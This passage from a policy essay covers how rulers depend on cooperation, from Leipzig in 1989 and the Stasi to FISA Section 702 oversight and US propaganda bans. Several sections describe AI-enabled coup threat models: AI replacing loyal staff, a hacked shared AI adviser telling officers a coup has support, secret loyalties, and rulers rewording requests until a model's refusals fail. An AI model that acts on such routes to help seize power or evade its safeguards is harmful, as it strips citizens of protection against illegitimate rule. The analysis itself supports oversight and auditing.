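Each official's choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do. In a simple model, suppose that obeying earns a policeman 10 in pay and promotion, but that he would lose 40 if the regime fell and its successors put him on trial. He obeys as long as he puts the chance of a trial below 10/40, or 25 per cent. If he expects nearly everyone to obey, he may put it at 5 per cent. If he hears that half the militia is staying at home, he may put it at 40 per cent and call in sick. Widespread obedience and widespread refusal are both stable, and the same police force can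 move quickly from one to the other.

The ruler may then keep to a legal policy he likes less, because he gets more done with willing staff. Dragu and Polborn argue that a well-known human rights law can help even when courts are weak, because officials can use it to predict which orders their colleagues are likely to resist. Penalties for repression are real but uncertain. Greece prosecuted police and soldiers within two years of the fall of its military junta in 1974, while courts in Chile and Argentina took more than twenty years to convict hundreds of officials. After 1989, several Central and Eastern European countries barred people who had served the communist security apparatus from public posts.

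Even watching a population used to take a great deal of labour. The Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators of the MfS* puts the number of Stasi informers in 1989 at about 189,000, or one for every 90 citizens. The ministry also had about 91,000 full-time employees, so roughly one East German in 60 worked for it in some way. Some informers acted from conviction or a sense of duty, and others from fear of reprisals or hope of advancement. Young recruits often wanted recognition. The state had to find such people, keep them motivated and trust their reports. This surveillance did not prevent the marches, perhaps because the Stasi's information was of little use once half the militia stayed at home.

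### How opponents come to act together

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats policing a government as a coordination problem among citizens. Rulers respect limits when doing so is in their interest, which requires citizens to react together when a ruler oversteps. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) starts from a simple society with one sovereign and two citizens.

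Suppose that the ruler can take 3 a year from either citizen, A or B, that resisting costs each of them 1, and that resistance works only if both join in. If the ruler robs only B, A gains nothing this year by helping. She has a reason to help only if she expects to need B later. Suppose that B will never help her if she stands aside now, so the ruler will rob her too, every year from next year on. If she values each year at d times the year before, that loss is worth 3d/(1−d) to her today. She helps if this is at least 1, which is true whenever d is 1/4 or more, so even a fairly impatient citizen would help.

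It is harder for citizens to agree on what counts as overstepping, because their interests differ and a ruler can offer one group a share of what he takes from another. A constitution helps by marking a line in advance, so that each group knows which acts the others will resist. Weingast applies this idea to the English revolution of 1688. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, add that rules can coordinate collective punishment only if they have qualities such as clarity, stability and openness. A promise to use AI "responsibly" fails that test, but a ban on face recognition at demonstrations comes much closer.

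East Germany's constitution gave its citizens no such line to rely on, and the crowds themselves partly filled that role. Lohmann illustrates how with a small model. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Each values its fall at 1 and has a private cost of taking part, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A person joins if that cost is lower than the chance that their joining will tip the balance. If everyone expects nobody to join, nobody does, and the regime is safe. But the same ten people can also settle into a pattern in which each joins if the cost is below about 0.28. By the binomial formula, three or more then revolt about 57 per cent of the time. The two outcomes differ only in what people expect of each other, since the people and their grievances are the same.

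Lohmann's earlier article, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), studies 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which fell into five cycles of protest. She reads them as an informational cascade, in which each turnout made public some of what people had known only privately about how bad the regime was. People learn more from the turnout of ordinary, moderate citizens than from that of committed dissidents, who would march anyway. Once the information was public, the regime was no longer viable, and the demonstrations slowly died away.

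The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp disagrees about why people took part. He and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents at the end of 1990, and he concludes that protesters overestimated their chance of bringing down the regime. Lohmann replies that people who know a revolution succeeded cannot reliably report how confident they were beforehand, and that her model produces turnout without that error. Her objection to the survey is strong, but a model with ten people does little to explain why 70,000 came. On either account, people marched because of what they expected to happen, so a government that can shape those expectations can keep them at home. Mielke, the head of the Stasi, was trying to do this when he ordered his officers to keep Western journalists away.

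### Workforces loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could free a ruler from both kinds of restraint. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose loyalty they have to earn. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to one person from the start. Civil disobedience and strikes would lose much of their force, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace even his own allies, and would then have no one whose refusal he had to fear.

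AI would probably replace the informers first. Suppose that each of East Germany's 17 million people produced 10,000 words a day in calls and messages, and that an AI model could read a million words for 15 cents. Reading everything would cost about $9 million a year, which would pay fewer than 200 employees at $50,000 each. Citizens' phones would collect the data. The same system could read army officers' messages, so a general with Xu's doubts might lose his command before he received an order he could refuse.

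Forethought's other concern is exclusive access, in which a few officials or company executives have much stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan political strategy, spread targeted disinformation, find legal loopholes or break into military networks. In one of the report's scenarios, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser, and a small group hacks it so that it tells all of them at once that a coup already has broad support. Each officer then obeys because he expects the others to. In terms of the policeman's calculation above, the plotters have pushed each officer's estimate of the chance of a trial below 25 per cent without changing anything else.

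### How far the argument holds

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that their scenarios need AI far more capable than what existed when they published in April 2025. A ruler who hands his security to machines also risks losing it to a hacker, a hidden flaw or whoever built them, and their report describes hacking and secret loyalties as routes to a coup. A cautious dictator might well prefer colonels he has known for thirty years. Davidson and his colleagues reply that military competition or a crisis could push governments to deploy such systems before testing them properly. Errors also matter less for some tasks, since false alarms do little harm to a ruler who mainly wants people to be afraid.

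People would still have to supply chips and electricity, repair machines and maintain software. Each of them might matter more than a militiaman did, because a few dozen engineers could shut down a system that watches millions. But a ruler can pay, watch and threaten a few thousand technicians much more easily than 280,000 Stasi employees and informers. Technicians working on separate parts may also not know what the whole system does. Depending on these people would therefore still restrain a ruler, but probably much less than before.

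The strongest objection for now is that software cannot physically clear a ring road, and no state is publicly known to have robots that could clear 70,000 people from one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could fall below $1 with mass production, but they note that robots would need to improve greatly to match people at all tasks. Until then, a ruler facing a crowd like Leipzig's would need thousands of people to obey him.

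He might not have to face such a crowd, however. The marches grew from 5,000 people to 70,000 in two weeks, and a government that could identify the first 5,000 from their phones might stop the growth there. This could also fail. When the East German authorities jailed many opposition activists that September, the sentences set off acts of solidarity across the country. But those sentences were public, and a private warning to each marcher's phone or a quiet cut in a student's grant gives other people less to rally around. AI could weaken joint resistance in these ways well before it can replace the police.

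A ruler also does not have to automate everything. Suppose he needs 8,000 people to stop a march and only 4,000 come. If machines can do the work of the other 4,000, the operation can go ahead. Officers who expect this will think the regime more likely to survive, so they will worry less about being put on trial later, and more of them will come to work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar point about coups, which have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

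### AI that refuses orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, one remedy is to train it to refuse as some of them did. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that militaries divide control of AI weapons among several people.

Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors develop the legal version in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their employer and will break the law for him. A human henchman can lose his nerve, go to prison or confess, but these risks would not deter an AI system. They propose that developers design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal orders, and that the law bar governments in particular from using agents that would not.

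The events of 1989 show a weakness in the proposal. The Leipzig march was illegal under East German law because nobody had authorised it, and Straßenburg reported it as illegal that night. An AI system that followed only local law might have helped to break it up. In Beijing the authorities had declared martial law, and the court convicted Xu for disobeying it. Dragu and Polborn avoid this problem by defining the legal limit as fundamental human rights, which a ruler cannot change by passing a statute. An AI system that followed the law in this wider sense might have refused to help in both cities, but someone would first have had to decide that such rights override a government's orders.

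Even when everybody wants to obey the law, they may disagree about what it requires. Xu said that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could also discuss the use of troops. Yang said on 24 May that some in the military believed an order needed three leaders' signatures to be legitimate, including Zhao's. An AI system would have had to resolve such a dispute on the spot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar find problems with each obvious approach. Training AI to follow the intent of whoever wrote the rule gives that person too much power. Training it to defer to a committee or court would let the committee stage a coup. If the AI interprets the text itself, somebody may find a loophole that it thinks reasonable. They recommend searching for as many strange cases as possible in advance and testing the systems on them.

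Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, relies less on the letter of the law. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, a document it uses in training that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. The constitution notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic itself gives the order. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether people acquired it through a process widely seen as fair, whether it remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution absolutely prohibits Claude from helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control.

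These questions would have given a clearer answer in Leipzig than East German law did, since no court or election could check Honecker. But they are vaguer than law, and a government could reasonably object that a private company should not decide which of its orders are legitimate. Refusals can also fail when an operation is divided among AI systems. One system that translates messages and another that plans police rosters may each detect nothing wrong, although together they are suppressing a protest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that some misuse may become visible only across many sessions, and recommend that developers keep and review logs.

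Each member of the Leipzig militia decided for himself whether to obey, so the authorities lost some of their force and kept the rest. If copies of one AI model replaced the militia, they would tend to decide alike. The whole force would refuse if its training worked, but would obey if someone found wording that got around that training. A ruler could also try many wordings in private until one succeeded, which he could hardly do with soldiers.

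Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access Claude models. The company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit the constitution, so its published refusals give citizens little assurance about a version built for an intelligence agency. A government can also ask a supplier for a model without the refusals. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that employees of AI companies already use "helpful-only" models with few safeguards. If the supplier says no, as Anthropic did over some uses in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the government can go to another company, retrain a model whose weights anybody can download, or build its own. A company that refuses alone is therefore in much the same position as Xu, whose army went to Beijing without him.

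AI refusals would constrain a government more if the law barred its agencies from using systems that lack them, and if outside testers could examine the versions in use. A legislature might add these requirements to the yearly authorisation discussed in the previous section. Enforcement would depend on officials, courts and voters, whose power AI may weaken, so the requirements would need to be in place before the government had replaced many of its staff with AI.

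Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising. The state would then still need people willing to carry out repression, as it did in Leipzig, and machines would not have to understand constitutional law. A breach would also be hard to hide, because people would see a robot firing on a crowd. But the rule would not limit surveillance, and a government that no longer needed informers could still find the organisers long before it needed soldiers.

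## American intelligence agencies since 1978: courts and watchdogs

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho investigated how U.S. intelligence agencies had spied on Americans. The FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. The CIA had opened private mail, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had collected copies of telegrams from the companies that carried them. The agencies had done this without asking a judge, and presidents of both parties had used the FBI to learn about their critics.

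Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The agencies could still wiretap in secret to learn about foreign threats, but a judge had to approve each target in advance, and congressional committees would oversee the work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure, which still applies. An official identifies or describes the target, swears to the facts behind the suspicion and explains how the agency will limit what it collects about Americans. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which the act created, must then find probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. Only the government's lawyers appear before the judge. The government can appeal a refusal to a special court of review, but a target who doesn't know about the case cannot appeal an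 approval.

The act gave these judges a veto, like the one Parliament had over the Crown's money. But they sit in secret and depend on the agencies and the Justice Department to tell them when something has gone wrong.

### How Section 702 works

In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets the agencies collect foreigners' communications without a court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence first issue a certification covering a broad category of threat, such as foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure (Defense One, 2026). The certification includes procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the collected messages. The court reviews these procedures and either demands changes or approves them for up to a year.

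The government can then direct phone and internet companies to help it collect a target's communications. A target must be a foreigner who the agency reasonably believes is abroad. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of these people each year, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Section 702 surveillance also collects messages that Americans exchange with its targets. Suppose a chemist in Ohio exchanges emails with an engineer in Turkey whom the NSA has targeted. To tap the chemist's account, the FBI would have to show a judge probable cause. But her emails to the engineer are already in the Section 702 database, where an FBI agent can search for her address and read them without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search. Courts have not settled whether it sometimes requires a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and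 the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines a criminal case that raises this question.

The programme used to reach further. It once took in messages that merely mentioned a target, but Congress has since prohibited this "abouts" collection.

### What the checks caught, and when

The public learned about the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about several secret programmes to journalists. Techdirt's *backdoor searches* counts Section 702 among them. Another collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the secret court's approval. The judges and some legislators had known, so the 1978 system had worked as designed, but voters could not object to what was kept secret from them. Congress later ended the bulk collection of phone records and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions.

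The court has since found serious breaches. Statt (2019), in *FBI violated Americans' privacy by abusing access to NSA surveillance data*, reported a ruling that the FBI had made tens of thousands of improper searches for information on Americans in 2017 and 2018, violating both the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years without adding a warrant requirement. It required FBI agents to record a reason for each search about an American and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval, and it told the Justice Department to audit the searches. Within months the Justice Department learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let agents search the data without meeting these requirements. The FBI did not count or track searches made with the tool, according to a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal institute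 that campaigns for limits on surveillance. The court described the problem in a March 2025 opinion.

This makes the official totals hard to interpret. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports a rise from 5,518 to 7,413 searches, citing an FBI letter to two senators. The first figure may be too low because it comes from the period when the tool was in use. Any count also depends on how the agency defines a search.

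The court sometimes refuses the government. It rejected a new certification covering drug trafficking in February 2025 and did not approve one until April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. But in March 2025, despite the filtering tool, it approved the existing certifications for another year. It usually demands fixes while letting collection continue, so an agency that breaks the rules risks embarrassment and extra work but seldom risks losing the programme.

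On 17 March 2026 the court again approved a year of collection and again found fault with filters. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises reporting by *WIRED*, the filters let analysts pull Americans' messages out of the intercepted data without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. The court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools, according to government talking points that The American Prospect (2026) quotes from *The New York Times*. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, complained in April that earlier administrations would have worked with the court to fix the problems, but this one was reportedly appealing.

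The ruling itself stayed secret. The government has 180 days to publish a significant opinion. In 2025 it released the February refusal on day 180 and the March opinion on day 178. The deadline for the 2026 ruling was 13 September, and by late November the ruling was more than two months overdue, according to PPC Land's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. Since the government met the deadline twice in 2025, it probably could have published an edited version of this ruling in time.

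### A watchdog that the president can dismiss

Congress set up another check in 2004, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). Its members serve six-year terms and have access to classified programmes. The board reports on whether the agencies respect Americans' rights, but it can't order an agency to do anything.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left it with one active member, a Republican, and no quorum, as Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reports. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The board's statute does not expressly limit the president's power to dismiss its members, but Judge Reggie Walton inferred a limit from the board's purpose and ruled for them in May. Otherwise, he wrote, members would be "beholden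 to the very authority" they oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

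The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It held, six to three, that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the central bank, the Federal Reserve, because of its distinct history.

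PCLOB might have a stronger case than the trade commission because it only reads files and writes reports. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties by issuing regulations, judging cases or suing, and PCLOB does none of these. However, the old exception for expert bodies without much executive power rested on the precedent that the Court has now overruled. LeBlanc and Felten would also have to persuade the appeals court that Congress limited dismissal, which the statute doesn't expressly do.

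The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to respond, including a quorum rule, which prevents a commission from acting unless enough members are present. This restrains a regulator because the Senate can deny it a quorum by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. But applying the rule to a watchdog weakens oversight of the executive branch, because the president can halt the watchdog's work by dismissing members. It would be safer to let any single member see files and publish findings.

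The dismissals also made PCLOB's favorable findings less credible. In a 2026 report on Section 702, PCLOB found that the FBI's searches about Americans had declined steeply and that "abouts" collection had not resumed. Both findings may well be right, but readers know that the president had dismissed the members most likely to disagree.

### The lapse of 12 June 2026

Congress had given Section 702 an expiry date, as Parliament had done with the Mutiny Act. On 30 April 2026 it extended the programme by 45 days. Senator Wyden wanted a shorter extension but won a concession when the Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask the administration to release the March ruling within 15 days (The Intercept, 2026). The administration did not release it in that time. In a letter of 3 June, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the ruling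 described serious abuses affecting Americans' rights, but he could give the details only in a classified letter that they had to read in a secure office.

Other records were also slow to appear. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, asked the FBI for its records of rule-breaking under Section 702. The FBI planned a first release of 128 pages on 15 August, two months after the deadline for Congress to act.

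The renewal of Section 702 failed only partly because of surveillance. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Democrats opposed renewal after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Techdirt blames Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. The House left for its recess, and the law expired at the end of 12 June.

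Collection continued anyway because, under the transition rules, any order or directive already in force lasts until its own expiry date. The court's March approval therefore allowed collection until March 2027. Companies still had to comply and kept their protection from lawsuits. When Yahoo refused to obey a directive during a similar gap in 2008, the court ruled that the directive still bound it, according to another Brennan Center briefing. Once the March approval expires, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target under the 1978 procedure.

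On 6 June Cotton and Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify what they would lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such surveillance would rest on the president's own authority, as national security wiretapping did before 1978.

By late November Congress still hadn't renewed the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the new Congress takes over in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, wants the law renewed by then because he expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to insist on "a very different 702". One bill would extend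 the old law unchanged, and another would require a warrant to search the programme's data for Americans. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued to obtain the March ruling, which it calls the only legal document allowing the programme to continue.

The expiry date gave legislators some power over the agencies, but the nine months of further collection took away much of that power. The agencies lost nothing in June and could wait for a more favourable vote. If Congress had made the court's approval end with the statute, the administration would have had a much stronger reason to release the ruling.

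### Signals of good faith

Posner and Vermeule explain why this kind of secrecy hurts even an honest government. When officials tell a judge that answering a lawsuit would reveal state secrets, the judge cannot easily tell whether they are sincere. If Congress criticises the president, the public can't be sure which of them is right. Wyden's warnings leave voters in the same position, because they cannot read the ruling he describes.

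One remedy they propose is an independent commission that the president publicly promises to obey. They suggest that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush could have asked a respected commission to examine the evidence of Iraqi weapons and promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. He could still have legally broken that promise, but doing so would have caused him serious political damage. A president with bad motives would not have wanted to take that risk, so making the promise would have given the public some evidence of his good motives. A commission appointed after the event is less useful, because it only suggests that the president will accept scrutiny next time.

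Their other remedies include appointing potential whistleblowers from the other party, as Roosevelt did, and accepting limits on the power to dismiss officials. Such limits make a promise to leave an agency alone more believable.

PCLOB combined most of these features, and one president dismantled in a day what others had accepted. Posner and Vermeule would have some answer to this, since they explicitly separate restraining a bad president from helping a well-meaning one. A signal by one president also gives no information about the next, which is the type shift problem. But the Supreme Court has now weakened the device even for well-meaning presidents. After *Slaughter*, a president probably can't make a binding promise not to dismiss a watchdog that exercises executive power.

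Events in 2026 support their argument about appointments, since Trump lost Democratic votes for a surveillance power that many Democrats had supported when he chose Pulte. Their argument about whistleblowers has less support. Wyden has seen the secret ruling and objects to it, but he cannot explain why because it is classified. An insider from the other party reassures the public only if he can lawfully tell it what he has found.

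Posner and Vermeule go further in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), arguing that politics restrains presidents and law mostly does not. Huq (2012) replies in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* that the two work together. His best example is from September 2008, when the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for legislation to rescue the banks. Even in a financial emergency, on a technical subject few legislators understood, the executive needed Congress to act. Congress also blocked President Obama's plan to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay when it barred him from spending money to move the prisoners.

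The record of Section 702 fits Huq's account better than the book's. The votes of April and June 2026 took place because a statute had an expiry date, not because a wave of public anger forced them. The FBI's uncounted searches became a scandal because Congress had required it to count them. Yet the 180-day publication rule did not get the March ruling published, and by late November nobody had faced consequences for the delay. Huq warned that cooperation between legal and political checks might be getting rarer and more fragile, and this failure is a good example.

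### Rules for analysts and the use of language models

Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using large language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans. The trouble with the filters, which involved much simpler software, suggests how. The rules apply when somebody searches for an American. But if an analyst asked a model to summarise what the Turkish engineer and his contacts are planning, the model would read the Ohio chemist's emails and might describe her, although nobody had typed her name. The agency would probably be the first to decide, in secret, whether this legally counts as a search about an American.

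The number of searches would also rise, because an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps, might run a thousand searches where a person now runs one. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes approving each of the FBI's 7,413 searches, the work takes about 1,850 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Approving a thousand times as many at the same pace would take more than 900 lawyers, so the FBI would have to approve searches in bulk or let software approve them.

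Written reasons would also lose value. A human agent who has to justify a search in writing may think twice about it, and may have to defend the reason later. A model can write a plausible justification for any search in a second, so the justification is little evidence that the search was warranted.

The technology could also make the rules stricter. A database could refuse to show a model any message involving an American until a named official had approved it. It could also record every attempt, whereas no one can record every time an analyst glances at a colleague's screen. The agencies could build such controls now, but the filters suggest that they will not always do so unprompted.

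### Data that agencies can buy

Even if Section 702 were perfect, agencies could get around it by buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Many phone apps collect similar records, which companies sell to data brokers, who sell them to advertisers and government agencies. Agencies have taken the view that the warrant rule applies when they compel a company to hand over records, but not when they buy them.

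No court certifies these purchases from data brokers each year, and no statute requires the buyer to count its searches. The purchases would have continued even if collection under Section 702 had stopped on 12 June. Wyden told the Senate in April that the debate on renewing Section 702 was its only chance that year to close this "data broker loophole".

Language models make the purchased data more useful. Location records usually carry a device number instead of a name, but an analyst can identify the owner from where the phone is at night. Doing this by hand took enough time that agencies had reason to reserve it for people they already suspected. A model can do it for everyone in the data and combine the results with purchased records of spending or web browsing. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial models gives it a surveillance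 tool that it could use on Americans. This risk was one of the issues in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Requiring a warrant for purchases would close most of the gap if the rule also covered data that contractors buy and analyse for an agency.

### What an auditor would have to see

An auditor checking an agency's use of AI would need a log of every query, including those the model generates. The log would also have to record which files the model opened, what it produced and who received the result. The auditor would need the instructions the agency gives the model, with the date and author of every change. A list of the databases connected to the model would show whether the agency had added purchased data to the intercepts.

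Reading all the logs would be impossible, but a random sample can be enough. If a fraction q of sessions break the rules, the chance of finding at least one breach in a sample of n sessions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one session in a thousand breaks the rules, a sample of 500 has a 39 per cent chance of including a breach, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises any breach in the sample and that the logs are complete. Sampling would not have caught breaches involving the FBI's filtering tool, because the tool left no record to sample. The auditor should therefore compare the logs with the computing power the agency has used, since a large gap would suggest unrecorded work. The auditor could also test the controls directly by planting records of invented Americans in the data and checking whether the system reports on them without approval.

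The agencies have serious arguments against much of this. They say Section 702 contributes to more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Security officials and legislators of both parties told Defense One that a warrant requirement would slow or weaken intelligence work as threats from China, Iran and others grow. An analyst who sees foreign hackers inside an American hospital's network may need to search for the hospital's name within minutes to warn it. Secrecy also matters, because a target who learns which services the NSA can read will switch to another, and publishing a model's instructions would help people write messages that it overlooks.

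These arguments are strongest against advance approval and full publication, and much weaker against a cleared auditor who reads the logs afterwards and delays no search. An emergency exception, with a review the next day, could cover the hospital. Legal rules are also less sensitive than targets, and the edited opinions of 2025 show that the government can publish the rules without revealing the targets.

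The auditor also needs protection from the people it audits. Life tenure as federal judges protects the members of the surveillance court, which went on finding breaches after PCLOB had lost its quorum. The court could appoint its own technical auditors, or Congress could employ them in the legislative branch, where the president could not dismiss them. Either kind of auditor would still depend on the agencies to open their systems. A law could automatically end the court's approval of a programme if an agency withholds its logs or the government misses the deadline for publishing a ruling. Agencies would then risk losing a valuable programme over an administrative delay, so the law would need to let a judge, not the agency, grant a short extension.

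## The American ban on domestic propaganda since 1948

The laws limiting what the American government may tell its citizens are older than the surveillance laws. They began in 1948, when Congress authorised a service to influence opinion abroad and did not want it to influence Americans as well. A breach of these laws leaves much less for an auditor to inspect than a breach of the surveillance laws.

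### A service for foreigners

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 let the secretary of state spread information about the United States abroad through the press, radio, films and information centres. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* (2012) explains that the original text did not explicitly ban domestic use of this material. The Act provided domestic access only for members of Congress and the American press, who could examine the material at the State Department. *Apple Pie Propaganda* (2015), a law journal article, calls this a de facto ban.

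Congress made the ban explicit in 1972, after a plan to broadcast the service's material to American viewers. By then the U.S. Information Agency ran the service. Senator J. William Fulbright won an amendment against distributing the agency's material inside the country. He wanted the government's foreign stations to join "the graveyard of Cold War relics", according to MountainRunner's *Fact-check*. In 1985 Senator Edward Zorinsky, unhappy with the agency's management, added a ban on using its money "to influence public opinion in the United States". From 1990 anyone could ask the national archivist for the agency's material 12 years after its release abroad.

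The ban on distribution was crude, but outsiders could detect a breach by checking whether an American station had aired a film. The internet made the ban almost impossible to keep, since anyone in Ohio could open a website meant for listeners in Iran. Supporters of repeal also argued that Americans ought to know what their government told foreigners. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, backed repeal and pointed out that the ban had also exempted the material from freedom-of-information requests. Congress put the change in the annual defence bill, and it took effect on 2 July 2013. American broadcasters can now get the material on request, according to *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*, a page by USAGM, the agency that runs the government's stations broadcasting abroad.

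The U.S. Code still forbids the State Department and the broadcasters from spending their money to influence American opinion, and USAGM's 2019 internal guidelines limit its networks to seeking foreign audiences abroad. Critics of the 2012 proposal saw a contradiction, since material written to influence foreigners will presumably influence any Americans who see it. The remaining ban depends on what officials intended, which is much harder to prove than whether a broadcast took place.

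The amendment also narrowed the ban, which attracted less notice. The ban now applies to the State Department and the broadcasters "and to no other department or agency". Other agencies, including the Defense Department, had considered themselves bound by the old law and had limited their communications accordingly. For some years the ban had therefore restrained more of the government than Congress had probably intended, and the amendment removed the reason for that caution.

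### The yearly spending rule

Smith-Mundt never covered agencies whose job includes talking to Americans, such as the health department. For these, Congress relies on a sentence it has put in its spending laws since 1951, which forbids agencies and their contractors to use public money for "publicity or propaganda" inside the United States unless Congress has authorised it. The restriction lapses if Congress leaves it out of the next spending law, so this arrangement, unlike the Mutiny Act, favours the government if legislators do nothing.

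The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has interpreted the ban's wording case by case. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide by the American campaign group Protect Democracy, lists three kinds of forbidden communication. The first is purely partisan material, such as a media analysis, paid for by the Education Department, that assessed whether "the Bush Administration/the GOP" was committed to education. The second is self-aggrandisement, or puffery about an agency and its head. The third is covert communication, in which an agency writes a message that appears to come from an independent source. GAO can settle a charge of covert communication largely by establishing who wrote the message and whether the audience could tell.

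GAO's best-known finding of this kind concerned Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. After Congress added a drug benefit, the agency in charge sent television stations finished news stories about it, in which people hired by a subcontractor played the reporters. GAO later told Congress that packages like these often came with a script for the station's own presenter. At least 40 stations in 33 markets showed the Medicare videos, according to the trade publication HME News (2004). California Healthline's *Bush Administration Video News Releases To Promote New Medicare Law Illegal* reports that some newsrooms had misread the label or taken the package for independent journalism.

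GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004) ruled that the stories were covert propaganda. Congress had barred spending on such propaganda, so the agency had in effect spent money it did not have. This violated the Antideficiency Act, which required the agency to report the violation to Congress and the president.

Two months later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued its own opinion in response. Medicare's administrator, Mark McClellan, then told senators that he was bound by the Justice Department's view, and that such videos were legal if the information in them was accurate. According to Farsetta, who reported his testimony, McClellan would not rule out using the videos again, though they would not be a "main part" of the next campaign.

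In July 2004, members of Congress asked GAO about similar videos from the White House drug policy office. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (January 2005) found that these were also covert propaganda, because local stations had run them as their own news. The Office of Legal Counsel told agencies in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* that GAO is part of the legislative branch and that its legal advice does not bind them.

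A December 2015 finding concerned a practice closer to what AI makes possible. The Environmental Protection Agency had written a social media message for supporters to post under their own names, without disclosing that the agency had written it. The supporters had agreed to post it, but their readers saw what looked like many citizens who had reached the same opinion independently.

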